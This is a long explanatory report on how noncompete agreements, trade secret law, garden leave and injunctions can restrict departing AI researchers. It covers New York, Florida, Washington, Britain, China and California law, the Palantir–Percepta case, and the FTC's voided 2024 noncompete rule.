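# Noncompete Agreements, Trade Secret Law and Inevitable Disclosure as Means of Keeping AI Researchers

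## What a departing AI researcher takes along and how the law can restrict it

When an AI researcher in the United States quits, the former employer has several legal ways to limit where the researcher works next or what knowledge the researcher uses there. Some rest on contracts, which the researcher usually signed when starting the job. Others rest on trade secret law, which protects valuable confidential information even without a signed agreement. None of these methods is new, and many of the leading cases concern sales executives and customer lists, but their use against people who know how to train large AI models is fairly recent.

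AI companies seem to be suing over trade secrets more often. In *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, Schliep (2026) attributed this to competition for engineers and to the thin protection that other intellectual property law gives AI technology. Weld (2026) added, in *New Tech, Diluted Noncompetes Drive Up Trade Secret Cases*, that AI tools make it easier for employees to take secrets with them while noncompetes become harder to enforce. Both articles rely on the impressions of lawyers and other experts, which are weaker evidence than a count of cases. The most prominent current dispute began in July 2026, when Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that former Apple employees had kept confidential information. By late November OpenAI had countersued, as Hines (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*.

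### Files, remembered specifics and general skill

A researcher can leave with files such as source code, training data, internal documents or a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. Weights are far too large to memorize, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills about two terabytes. Taking files therefore means copying them, which tends to leave traces in access logs and on devices. Mondaq's *Tools Of The Trade (Secrets)* recounts that in *Waymo v. Uber*, the 2017 suit over self-driving cars, Waymo alleged that its former engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded thousands of files. The parties may dispute the facts in such a case, but they rarely dispute that the files belong to the employer and that a court can order the employee to return them.

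General skill, at the other end, is the knowledge and ability that a worker gains in one job and may lawfully use in the next. For an AI researcher, this includes knowing how to diagnose a faulty training run, how to write code that keeps thousands of chips busy, and which experiments are worth the money. If the law barred people from taking this along, hardly anyone could change employers within a profession. The law firm Procopio's *California’s Ban on Non-Competes Is Reshaping Competition Through Trade Secret Litigation* advises companies to tell new recruits to rely on this general knowledge and experience and to leave a former employer's confidential information behind.

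Remembered specifics fall between the two. A training recipe, for example, covers which data to use and in what proportions, how large to make the model, how fast to let it learn at each stage, and what to do when training becomes unstable. The essentials might fit on a page or two, and someone who has worked on the recipe for a year will remember them without notes. Other examples are a failed experiment and a compute plan, which covers how many chips the laboratory will have, when they arrive and which model they are for.

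These specifics are the hard case, partly because they can count as trade secrets even if they were never written down. The usual legal definition, as National Law Review's *AI May Be the Missing Link to Your Company's Trade Secret Theft* sets it out, covers methods, techniques and processes, and does not require a written record. Some courts have nevertheless protected only written information. In *Avnet v. Wyle* (1993), which Dogan and Slater (2023) cite in *The Long Shadow Of Inevitable Disclosure*, Georgia's highest court upheld an order that covered only written customer information and left the former employees free to use whatever customer information they had "in their minds". That rule is easy to apply, but it would leave most of an AI laboratory's valuable knowledge unprotected, since a good recipe is worth more to a well-funded rival than old documents.

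Where the Georgia rule does not apply, though, enforcement is still difficult in practice, because an employer cannot search a researcher's memory or get its contents back. If the researcher proposes a learning schedule at a competitor, it may come from the old employer's recipe, a published paper or ordinary good judgment, and the researcher may not know which. It is even harder to prove that the researcher used knowledge of failed experiments, because using it means not doing something. The new employer never spends a month on the dead end, and this leaves no product or line of code as evidence.

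A competitor may be able to rebuild a secret even from a researcher's incomplete memory of it. The attorney writing in the National Law Review says clients worried that AI had helped a competitor reconstruct stolen information from fragments. These are a lawyer's accounts of clients' concerns, and no court has tested them. But the idea is plausible for training recipes in particular, because a competitor with enough chips could fill the gaps by experiment once it knew roughly where to look.

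### The tools

A nondisclosure agreement is a promise not to reveal or use an employer's confidential information. It restricts what employees do with that information but not where they work. Nearly every technology company asks for one. Its weakness is that the employer has to discover a breach before it can act. According to Mondaq, if a senior engineer takes technical documents about unreleased products to a competitor, the agreement may neither prevent their use nor establish what happened. The employer has even less evidence when the engineer takes the information only in memory.

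A noncompete agreement is a promise by an employee not to work for a competitor, or start one, for a time after leaving. Employers like these agreements because a breach is easy to detect from where the researcher now works, without investigating what the researcher remembers. Most states enforce them if they are reasonable. According to Dogan and Slater, that generally depends on whether the employee had access to trade secrets, confidential information or customer goodwill that a move would threaten, and on whether the agreement's length and geographic reach fit that threat. California, where much of the AI industry is based, does not enforce noncompetes against ordinary employees.

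A nonsolicitation agreement is narrower, since the employee promises only not to recruit former colleagues, or not to pursue the old employer's customers, for some period. The promise about colleagues probably matters more to an AI laboratory, because the knowledge behind a large model is usually spread across a team. A competitor that hires one member gets only part of that knowledge, but may get all of it by hiring six. The employee can still take the new job, and colleagues can still follow on their own initiative.

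Garden leave is a period in which an employer keeps paying a departing employee but bars them from working, either there or for a new employer. (The name is British and comes from the idea that the employee stays home and gardens.) The delay gives the employee's knowledge time to lose value. A plan for the next training run may be worth a great deal in March and very little by December, when the model is out and competitors have moved on. Because the employee is paid, garden leave is easier on them than an unpaid noncompete agreement, but it is expensive for the employer where salaries are as high as they are in AI research.

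A company can bring a trade secret suit without relying on a contract. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Misappropriation means acquiring a trade secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent. Most states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law, and since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) has let owners sue in federal court as well. According to the National Law Review, a winning owner can collect either its actual losses and the other side's unjust gains or a reasonable royalty, with extra damages of up to twice that amount and attorney fees in the worst cases. To win, the owner must identify the information, show that it protected that information before the dispute, and prove the misappropriation. It can often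 sue the new employer too, which may make a competitor hesitate to make an offer.

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. To get one, an employer must bring a claim, either for breach of one of these agreements or for misappropriation. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order, a short emergency injunction, within days, and can punish a person who disobeys for contempt of court. Injunctions matter more to a laboratory than damages because money paid three years later does not make a recipe secret again. Dogan and Slater explain that in an ordinary trade secret case, the injunction forbids an imminent use or disclosure of the secret, or requires the return or destruction of material that has already leaked.

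### Duties about information and duties about employment

Dogan and Slater distinguish duties concerning information from duties concerning employment, and most of these tools impose one or the other. Under a nondisclosure agreement, the employee may work anywhere but may not use certain knowledge. A noncompete agreement bars the employee from certain jobs, whatever knowledge they would require. Garden leave also restricts employment, while a trade secret injunction usually restricts the use of information.

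Apple's complaint named two people who had gone to OpenAI, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan. According to Mondaq, Apple asked for orders against acquiring, using or disclosing its secrets and for the return of confidential material, but did not ask the court to bar either of them from working at OpenAI, because a broader request would have been difficult, if not impossible, to enforce in California.

In some states, the inevitable disclosure doctrine lets a court restrict an employee's new job on the ground that the employee could not help using the old employer's secrets in it. Dogan and Slater object that this conflates a promise about information with a promise about employment, and that it imposes a restriction employees never agreed to. The employer's argument also deserves some weight, because if a secret exists only in someone's head, an order not to use it is close to unenforceable, and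 an order about the job may be the only one that works. But such an order takes the researcher's general skill off the market too, although the employer has no claim to that skill.

None of these tools obliges anyone to keep working. Most American employees can resign at any time. If a researcher who signed on for a fixed term leaves early, a court may award damages but will not order the researcher to return. Judges have long refused to supervise unwilling work, and the Thirteenth Amendment to the Constitution forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. An employer can make leaving costly, for instance with a stay-or-pay term, which makes a worker owe money if the job ends before a set date. Beyond that, it can at most keep the researcher idle or working on something else for a period. That may be enough for a laboratory that mainly wants to deny knowledge to a rival,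 but it achieves very little for one that needs the researcher's work.

### Laboratories under government control

All of this assumes a private employer. A state-controlled lab (an AI developer that the federal government runs, owns or controls) could take four forms, which differ in who employs the researcher.

The government could run the laboratory as a federal agency, with researchers on the federal payroll, as it does at the Naval Research Laboratory. It could set up a government corporation, a separate legal body that it owns, like the Tennessee Valley Authority, which produces electricity. It could also own the site and hire a contractor to operate it, as the Department of Energy does at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the staff work for a private company. Finally, the laboratory could stay in private hands while the government controlled it through a majority of the votes,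 the right to appoint directors or a veto over important decisions.

In each form the government might use the same contracts and lawsuits as any other employer or owner. It can also do things that no private company can, such as classify information and prosecute people who reveal it, withdraw a security clearance, or forbid the export of a technology. Soldiers cannot simply resign, which is the clearest exception to the freedom to quit. A rough test of whether a power belongs only to government is whether a private firm could do the same thing with a contract and a civil suit. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed letting the government block the training or release of AI models. Only a government could do this in every laboratory, since an owner can stop training runs only in its own.

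As of early December 2026, the federal government does not appear to own or control any American frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models). The Next Web's *Trump tells TIME the US might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported in October that President Trump said no when asked whether he would nationalize the leading laboratories, but said "I might" about taking shares in them. OpenAI had reportedly offered a 5% stake in July, which SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* estimated to be worth nearly $43 billion. Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic.

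The government has become a shareholder elsewhere on a large enough scale to make the question less hypothetical. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* took its number from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. The headline overstates what the government owns, because Cato's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists 22 of the 41 deals as only announced, 15 as closed and four as partly closed. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Mint as *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, counts 43 deals, mostly in chips, raw materials and quantum computing, and names no frontier AI developer.

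A stake also falls short of control. The government is the largest shareholder of the chipmaker Intel, with roughly 10%, but Intel still employs its engineers on its own terms. At U.S. Steel the government holds a "golden share", which Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* describes as a right to veto certain business decisions without a conventional economic interest. Those decisions include plant closures. A similar share in an AI company could in principle cover decisions about staff and security, if its terms included them. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a 50% public share with board positions, which would be much closer to control, as Chivers (2026) noted in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*.

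Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that this way of counting misses the point, because nationalization begins with equity stakes, government purchasing, export controls and national-security vetoes, and so has already begun. This may well be right as a description of political influence. But it changes less than it seems to for a researcher who wants to leave, because none of those measures by itself changes who the employer is or what the employment contract contains.

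### A researcher in San Francisco

A hypothetical researcher at a San Francisco laboratory works on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. The researcher remembers a training recipe better than any the laboratory's rivals have, but has taken no code, model weights, notebooks or other files. The researcher would like to accept a job offer from a competitor.

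The knowledge the employer wants to protect is more specific than general skill, but the researcher carries both in memory. The employer therefore has no download to show a judge and nothing to ask the researcher to return. The employer might be an ordinary private company, a federal agency, a government corporation, a contractor running a government site or a private firm under government control.

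## Noncompete agreements outside California and the failed federal ban

If the same researcher worked in New York, Seattle or Miami, the employer would probably use a noncompete agreement, and the employer's chance of enforcing it would depend mostly on the state. Congress has never passed a general law on noncompetes, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, tried to ban them nationwide in 2024 and failed.

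### The reasonableness test

In most states judges decide whether a noncompete is reasonable, and New York's test is fairly typical. In *Palantir Technologies, Inc. v. Jain*, a 2026 federal decision about an AI company, Judge Oetken took the test from a 1999 ruling by the state's highest court. The restraint must go no further than the employer's legitimate interest requires, must not cause the employee undue hardship and must not harm the public. An agreement that fails any of these requirements is invalid.

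New York employers have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets and customer goodwill, and in avoiding the special harm of losing someone whose services are unique. Keeping a talented person away from a rival is not in itself a legitimate interest. A laboratory should easily be able to show a legitimate interest in the case of a pretraining researcher, since a current training recipe is very likely a trade secret. The interest in unique services is harder to justify, because it comes close to giving the employer a claim on the person's skill. A judge might accept it for a famous scientist but is unlikely to accept it for everyone who has worked on a large model.

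Limits of time and place will seldom decide a case about AI. Oetken found one year reasonable, noting that New York's highest court had accepted eighteen months, and he accepted the lack of a geographic limit because Palantir sells worldwide. Any large AI laboratory could make the same argument about geography. Employees have a better argument about time. In *EarthWeb v. Schlack* (1999), another federal judge in New York found a year too long for an employee of an internet company because the industry was changing so fast. That reasoning seems at least as strong for a compute plan that will be out of date in nine months.

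A contract also needs consideration, meaning that each side gives something in return for the other's promise. A new job is generally enough. States differ on whether keeping an existing job is enough for employees who sign later. Washington requires the employer to give them something more until the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1155* (2026) takes effect in June 2027. Illinois requires either two more years of employment or a separate benefit. In such states, a laboratory that lost half a team to a rival and then wanted the other half to sign would have to offer them something in return.

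Judges also differ over what to do with a clause that is too broad. Some refuse to enforce any of it. Others strike out the offending words, which lawyers call blue-penciling, or rewrite the clause to make it reasonable. In New York, a judge may enforce part of a clause if the employer acted in good faith, but making signing a condition of the job counts against the employer. Florida's ordinary noncompete statute requires judges to narrow an overbroad clause instead of discarding it. If a judge narrows a clause under Washington's outgoing law, the employer must pay the employee $5,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The penalty makes sense as a deterrent. Without it, an employer that expects a judge to do no more than trim the clause has little reason to write a narrow one, and employees who never consult a lawyer will probably assume they have to obey.

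### Palantir's suit over Percepta

Palantir sells data analysis and AI software to governments and companies. In October 2025 it sued two former employees, Radha Jain and Joanna Cohen, and in December it added a third, Hirsh Jain. All three had gone to Percepta, an AI company created by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, and Hirsh Jain was Percepta's chief executive. Radha Jain and Cohen had promised not to perform their old job functions for twelve months at any business the same as or similar to Palantir's.

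Oetken concluded that this clause was probably unenforceable. Palantir had 711 customers, and its own representative could not think of an industry where it had none, so nearly any company working with AI was "similar" to it in some sense. The limit to old job functions narrowed the clause very little, because it covered any function the employee had ever performed at Palantir, even if that function was a minor part of the new job. Cohen had managed people, so she could not have managed anyone at an AI company that served clients. When asked which positions the two could have taken at Percepta, Palantir named janitor and chief operating officer.

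Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Gets Partial Win in Fight With Ex-Workers at AI Startup* (2026) reported on February 18 that the court granted Palantir some relief. Judge Oetken barred Hirsh Jain from recruiting Palantir's staff for twelve months and Radha Jain for twenty-four, both from November 3, 2025. Cohen may not use or disclose Palantir's confidential information. These orders are preliminary and last at most until the final judgment. Oetken declined to remove Hirsh Jain from Percepta because his contract contained no noncompete and the judge saw no reason to add one.

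The evidence behind the orders included messages between the two Jains, in which one wrote of being ready to "pillage the best devs" at Palantir. Cohen had sent company documents to her own phone on the day she resigned, deleted them from her laptop and photographed her work screen, and she could not give a specific reason for any of it. Oetken inferred from this conduct that Palantir's information was at risk. A careful researcher who took no files and recruited nobody would have given the judge much less to act on.

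Palantir also gained time. On November 3, Radha Jain and Cohen agreed to stop working for Percepta until the judge had ruled, which kept them from working there for about three and a half months, although the noncompete itself was probably invalid. The pause was of limited value because they had already been at Percepta for most of a year. But an employer that sued in the first week might get the same agreement from defendants worried about the cost of litigation, and a few months may be most of what a laboratory needs to protect its next training run.

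### A twelve-month ban on "any frontier AI developer"

Suppose the pretraining researcher, now in New York, had promised not to work for "any frontier AI developer" for twelve months. This clause is much narrower than Palantir's, because only a few companies train the most capable models. The researcher could still join a university, a hospital or one of the many startups that build products on other companies' models. Oetken left room for clauses like this where the industry is distinct and the employee can find work in the same profession outside it.

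The contract would need to define "frontier", though. Otherwise, an employee cannot tell whether the word covers a startup that has bought many chips but released nothing. A list of named competitors would solve the problem. A threshold for the computing power used in training might also work, if outsiders can find out how much a company uses.

The promise also has no limit on the kind of work. It would keep the researcher from testing a rival's models for dangerous behavior, or from selling them, although a pretraining recipe would be of little use in either job. Oetken contrasted Palantir's clause with the one upheld in *IBM v. Papermaster* (2008), which applied only to companies competing with divisions where the employee had worked in the previous two years. A laboratory could copy that approach and restrict only pretraining work.

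That change fits the restraint more closely to the secret but does little to reduce the hardship on the researcher. Training very large models takes more chips than almost anyone outside the frontier companies has, so even a short list of forbidden employers may include nearly every place where a pretraining specialist can do that work. Paying the researcher's salary for the year would ease the financial hardship but would not keep the researcher from falling behind in the field. If the researcher knows the current recipe, a New York judge would probably enforce a paid clause that names the rivals and covers only pretraining. A clause that bars work for "any frontier AI developer," without naming rivals, looks much riskier for the employer, especially if every engineer and office manager in the company has signed it.

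### Florida and Washington

Florida has made noncompetes much easier to enforce against well-paid employees. The Florida Legislature's *Florida Contracts Honoring Opportunity, Investment, Confidentiality, and Economic Growth (CHOICE) Act* (2025) allows noncompetes of up to four years for people whose salary is more than twice the average wage in the relevant county. Jackson Lewis, an employment law firm, puts that threshold between $80,000 and nearly $150,000, depending on the county. Bonuses do not count, but most AI researchers would qualify on base pay alone. The employer has to tell the employee in writing of the right to consult a lawyer, allow at least seven days to consider the offer, and get a written acknowledgment that the job involves confidential information or customer relationships.

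The CHOICE Act's greater change is to injunctions. An employer seeking a preliminary injunction normally has to show that it will probably win and that waiting for a trial would do it irreparable harm. Under the Act, the judge must issue the injunction when the employer applies for it, and must also issue one against the new employer if asked. To have it lifted, the employee must prove one of three grounds by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. The grounds are that the new work is unlike that of the past three years and will not use the old employer's confidential information or customer relationships, that the new employer is not a competitor, or that the old employer has failed to pay what it promised. A pretraining researcher who moves to a rival's pretraining team could use only the third. The researcher could not have the injunction lifted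 by proving that the old employer's training recipe had become worthless, even though it almost certainly would be after three or four years.

The act also allows garden leave, a notice period of up to four years. The employer must keep paying the salary and providing health, life and disability insurance, but not discretionary bonuses. After the first 90 days the employee no longer has to work, and may take another job only with the employer's permission. The employer can shorten the period on 30 days' notice. Any time the employee spends idle on notice is subtracted from a later noncompete, so someone who signed both for the maximum and stopped work after 90 days would be out of the field for about four years after stopping. The employer does not have to pay the employee during the noncompete.

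The act covers people who work mainly in Florida, whatever law their contract names. It also covers people who work elsewhere if their employer has its principal place of business in Florida and uses a contract under Florida law. Lawyers have generally given July 1, 2025 as the act's effective date, but a note to the Florida Senate's *Covered noncompete agreements* (2025) gives August 15, because the governor let the bill become law without signing it. Agreements that do not meet the act's conditions remain under the older statute. That statute requires the employer to show a legitimate interest and reasonable limits, as Bohorquez (2025) explains in *Florida CHOICE Act expanding employer non-compete options takes effect*.

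Washington State, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, will void all noncompete agreements with employees and independent contractors from June 30, 2027, including those already signed. The governor signed the law, House Bill 1155, on March 23, 2026. It also prohibits employers from threatening to enforce a noncompete and requires them to make reasonable efforts to notify affected current and former workers by October 1, 2027. Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026) lists California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma as the states that had already enacted bans.

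The Washington ban also covers contract terms that make people return or forfeit pay because they take another lawful job. Much of an AI researcher's pay may be in stock, and without this provision an employer might get around the ban by canceling the stock of anyone who joins a competitor. Nondisclosure agreements and narrow nonsolicitation agreements remain lawful. The ban also has an exception for people who acquire or dispose of at least 1% of a business. Legislators may have intended it for company sales, but its wording could also cover an early researcher at a startup who receives a large block of shares.

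For now, a Seattle researcher can still be subject to a noncompete. It is enforceable only if the employee earns more than $126,858.83 in 2026, according to National Law Review's *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape* (2026), and judges presume that a term over eighteen months is unreasonable. Current rules will continue to govern lawsuits filed before the ban takes effect, which gives an employer some reason to sue early.

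The two legislatures disagreed on the facts as well as the policy. Florida's legislature found that nondisclosure agreements and similar contracts do not protect companies adequately. Washington's found that businesses have more specific and effective ways to protect their secrets, and that even highly paid employees seldom negotiate a noncompete in any meaningful way. For knowledge that a researcher carries only in memory, Florida's argument about enforcement is stronger than Washington's, but it falls far short of justifying a four-year noncompete.

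Many other states take positions in between. Massachusetts generally limits noncompetes to twelve months and requires the employer to pay at least half the employee's salary during that time or provide other agreed compensation. New York's legislature passed a ban in 2023, but the governor vetoed it. Dozens of states restrict noncompetes by profession or income, according to Gibson Dunn's *Trump FTC Abandons Non-Compete Clause Rule, Prioritizes Enforcement Actions* (2025). Income limits protect lower-paid workers such as security guards and sandwich makers, but AI researchers generally earn too much to qualify.

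### Google DeepMind and British law

The best-known use of noncompetes by a frontier AI lab is in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reported in April 2025, based on former employees and earlier news reports, that DeepMind kept some staff from joining rivals for months after they quit, especially those on important projects such as its Gemini models. It also reported that some senior researchers faced a year of paid garden leave, and that one former employee questioned whether anyone would hire a person who couldn't start for a year.

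British courts apply much the same reasonableness test as most American courts. In May 2023 the government announced a three-month limit on noncompetes but lost the July 2024 election before enacting it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). The new government published its own options in November 2025. Withers' *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses* (2026) lists them: a limit on length, a complete ban, a ban below a salary threshold, or a ban below the threshold combined with a three-month limit above it. In February 2026 the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, endorsed combining a salary threshold with a time limit.

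A three-month limit would be a large change for a DeepMind researcher with a six-month noncompete, but it might not help one on a year's garden leave, who is still an employee. The 2023 plan expressly exempted garden leave and paid notice periods. If a new law does the same, DeepMind could keep its senior staff from working for competitors for as long as it does now, provided it pays them and the courts accept the length.

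These restraints have not stopped people from leaving. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki on research and advanced engineering staff. In mid-2023 DeepMind hired about twelve of these staff for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Of those who left over the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The figures are worldwide and do not separate people who had noncompetes from people who did not, so they cannot show how many stayed because of a noncompete or how long the others had to wait. Still, they make it hard to believe that a noncompete period on full pay is much of a deterrent when a competitor offers far more money.

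China, the other country with many advanced laboratories, regulates noncompetes by national statute. Its Labor Contract Law, in force since 2008, allows them only for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. They can last no more than two years, half the maximum in Florida, and the employer must pay monthly compensation throughout. If the contract does not set the amount, the default under the Supreme People's Court's rules is 30% of the employee's average monthly wage over the last year of employment, or the local minimum wage if that is higher. If the employer fails to pay for three months, the employee can ask a court to end the restraint.

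### The FTC's 2024 rule

The FTC tried to replace most of the variation within the United States with a single ban. In April 2024 it voted 3–2 for the Non-Compete Clause Rule, which was due to take effect that September. The rule would have barred employers from entering into new noncompete agreements with any worker, including independent contractors and unpaid interns, and made most existing agreements unenforceable. The main exception was for people selling a business. Employers would also have had to tell workers that their old agreements were no longer enforceable.

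The rule covered any term of employment, whatever its label, that prohibited a worker from taking another job or starting a business after leaving, penalized the worker for doing so, or functioned to prevent it. It allowed ordinary nondisclosure agreements. But if an AI laboratory had made its staff promise never to use anything they had learned about training models, that would probably have counted as a noncompete, because nobody could keep the promise and still work in the field. The rule also allowed garden leave on full pay, since the person remained employed.

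The FTC's ban would have let existing noncompetes for senior executives continue but prohibited new ones. It defined a senior executive as someone in a policy-making position who earned at least $151,164 a year, and the FTC estimated that less than 1% of workers qualified. Most AI researchers would easily have met the pay requirement but not the position requirement, because deciding how to train a model does not count as setting policy for the company. So the ban would have freed even a researcher earning several million dollars a year from an existing noncompete, but not the company's chief executive.

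The FTC estimated that about 30 million people, roughly one in five American workers, had noncompetes. It also expected the ban to raise wages by at least $400 billion over ten years. Ferguson (2025) used similar figures to oppose the rule in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, objecting that it would have extinguished 30 million private contracts and redistributed nearly half a trillion dollars.

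### Ryan v. FTC and the end of the ban

Ryan, a tax services firm in Texas, sued almost immediately, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, joined the case. On August 20, 2024, federal district judge Ada Brown set the rule aside nationwide, about two weeks before it was due to take effect.

The main dispute concerned two provisions of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Section 5 prohibits unfair methods of competition and lets the FTC bring cases against them. Section 6(g) lets it make rules to carry out the act. The FTC argued that the two together allowed it to declare a whole type of contract unfair. It had a precedent in *National Petroleum Refiners v. FTC* (1973), in which a federal appeals court upheld a rule that gas stations must post octane ratings. Brown read section 6(g) as a housekeeping provision about how the agency conducts its own business.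 She reasoned that Congress had put it in a list of mostly investigative powers and had attached no penalty to breaking rules made under it, as it probably would have if it had meant them to bind the entire economy.

Brown also held that the rule was arbitrary and capricious, a ground for striking down agency decisions that lack a reasoned explanation. She found that the FTC had relied on a handful of studies of state laws, although no state had ever enacted a ban as broad as the FTC's. It had not adequately explained why it needed to prohibit nearly all noncompetes instead of only the harmful ones, and had given too little thought to narrower alternatives. A future commission might meet these objections with better evidence and a more modest rule. But if Brown's first holding is right, the FTC cannot make binding competition rules at all, whatever its evidence.

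A federal judge in Pennsylvania, Kelley Hodge, had reached the opposite conclusion on that question a month earlier. In *ATS Tree Services v. FTC*, a tree care company asked for a preliminary injunction against the rule. Hodge refused, finding that the company faced no irreparable harm and that the FTC probably had the authority, since nothing in section 6(g) limited it to procedural rules. A judge in Florida then took a middle position in *Properties of the Villages v. FTC*, reasoning that the FTC could make some binding rules on competition but needed clearer permission from Congress for a ban with such large economic effects. ATS dropped its case after the Texas decision, so that case never brought the disagreement before an appeals court.

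The FTC appealed the Texas and Florida rulings under President Biden. On September 5, 2025, under President Trump, it announced that it had voted 3–1 to dismiss both appeals and accept Brown's order. The Texas appeal formally ended on September 8, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. As a result, no appeals court has ruled on whether the rule was lawful. Ferguson called the rule obviously illegal, which is hard to reconcile with Hodge's decision.

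Ferguson promised to challenge abusive noncompetes case by case, and did not defend noncompetes themselves. The FTC's first target was Gateway, the largest pet cremation company in the United States. According to Gibson Dunn, the law firm that had won the case for Ryan, the FTC alleged that Gateway made all new employees, whatever their job, sign a noncompete that typically barred them from the industry nationwide for a year. A proposed settlement prohibited the practice, with exceptions. The FTC also asked the public for information about noncompetes, particularly in health care, and Ferguson said that companies in industries where noncompetes were common would receive warning letters.

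This approach protects AI researchers much less than the rule would have. The Gateway settlement made exceptions for people who own shares in the company and for those with unique access to confidential information, and a pretraining researcher often fits both. Mark Meador, another commissioner, published a list of factors for judging noncompetes, which Gibson Dunn treats as a guide to the FTC's priorities. Some would favor the researcher, such as an employer with market power or a clause lasting more than a year or two. But the list also includes workers' pay and skill, and whether competitors would otherwise free-ride on the employer's investment. A laboratory would accuse a rival of such free-riding if it hired away researchers who knew the laboratory's training methods.

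### Federal laboratories and the rule

If the rule had survived, it would almost certainly not have applied to a laboratory run as a federal agency. It covered only employers within the FTC's jurisdiction, which extends to "persons, partnerships, or corporations". Courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). The rule's definition of "person" mentioned people acting under state authority but not federal authority. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Court also held that the main antitrust statute does not apply to the Postal Service, because it is part of the government.

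A government corporation could make a similar argument, but with less confidence, because the Court in *Flamingo* gave weight to the fact that Congress had considered making the Postal Service a government corporation and had chosen a different form. Much would depend on how Congress wrote the laboratory's charter.

A contractor operating a government site is a private employer, so the FTC's rule might have covered it. But the FTC's authority over corporations generally extends only to those that operate for their own profit or that of their members, and nonprofits run several of the national laboratories. Two researchers doing the same work at different government sites could therefore have had different rights, depending on whether their employers were nonprofits. The rule would have applied as usual to a private company that the government controlled only through votes or a golden share,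 but enforcing it would have meant one part of the federal government acting against a company that another part was running.

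## California's ban on noncompete agreements

California has banned most noncompete agreements since 1872, and the FTC tried to impose roughly the same rule nationwide in 2024. A researcher in San Francisco who remembers a lab's pretraining recipe can resign and start at a rival within days, even after signing a noncompete. But the ban has exceptions, one of which could matter a great deal if someone bought an entire lab, and courts in other states do not always apply the California rule.

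### A sentence from 1872

The core of the ban is one sentence in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024). Apart from a few listed exceptions, "every contract by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession" or in any trade or business "is to that extent void." Because of the phrase "to that extent," the rest of the contract remains in force, including the researcher's salary, stock and nondisclosure agreement.

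The legislature first enacted this sentence, in nearly the same words, as section 1673 of the Civil Code. American judges at that time generally enforced reasonable restraints on trade, and the commissioners who prepared the code complained that recent decisions had allowed such restraints to a "dangerous extent." Their examples were two agreements not to compete in running boats. In 1941 the legislature moved the sentence to its present place without changing its substance.

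California judges have not applied the ban's seemingly absolute wording literally to every contract. In *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc.* (2020), Justice Liu reviewed more than a century of cases for the California Supreme Court. In dealings between businesses, judges had usually asked whether the restraint was reasonable, and had upheld, for example, a merchant's promise to buy whiskey from a single distillery. But they had voided employees' promises not to compete after leaving a job without considering whether those promises were reasonable. Liu's opinion left this stricter rule unchanged.

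Judges have also voided penalties for competing. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the California Supreme Court voided a clause under which an employer had stopped paying a retiree's pension because the retiree went to work for a competitor. An AI laboratory that tried to take back vested stock from anyone who joined a rival would probably lose for the same reason. Unvested stock is different, because a researcher normally forfeits it by leaving for any reason. Someone with several million dollars of stock due to vest next spring has a strong motive to stay until then, which section 16600 does not remove.

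### Edwards v. Arthur Andersen

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, had meanwhile begun to enforce contracts that barred a person from only a narrow part of their field. The California Supreme Court ended this in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008).

Raymond Edwards, a tax accountant, joined the Los Angeles office of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 1997 and had to sign an agreement with three restrictions. For eighteen months after leaving, Edwards could not do the same kind of work for any client Edwards had served in the eighteen months before leaving. The agreement also barred soliciting any of the office's clients for twelve months and recruiting Andersen's staff for eighteen. These terms were mild by the standards of most states, because Edwards could still have joined a rival firm the next day or gone to work for a client.

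In 2002 the federal government indicted Andersen in connection with its investigation of the energy company Enron, and the firm began selling its practices. The bank HSBC, which was buying part of the tax practice, offered Edwards a job on the condition that Edwards release Andersen from all claims, in return for which Andersen would cancel the noncompete. Edwards refused to sign the release, so Andersen fired Edwards and withheld severance pay, and HSBC withdrew its offer.

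The trial judge ruled for Andersen because the agreement was narrow and left Edwards able to practice. Andersen defended that ruling by arguing that "restrain" in section 16600 meant "prohibit" (Kachmar, 2008). Under that reading, the section would void only a contract that shut someone out of a profession altogether. The California Supreme Court rejected both this argument and the Ninth Circuit's "narrow restraint" exception. It reasoned that the legislature could have limited the section to unreasonable or overbroad restraints but had not. An employee's noncompete is therefore void unless it fits an exception in the statute.

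The narrow, paid clause that a New York judge would probably enforce against the pretraining researcher is void in California.

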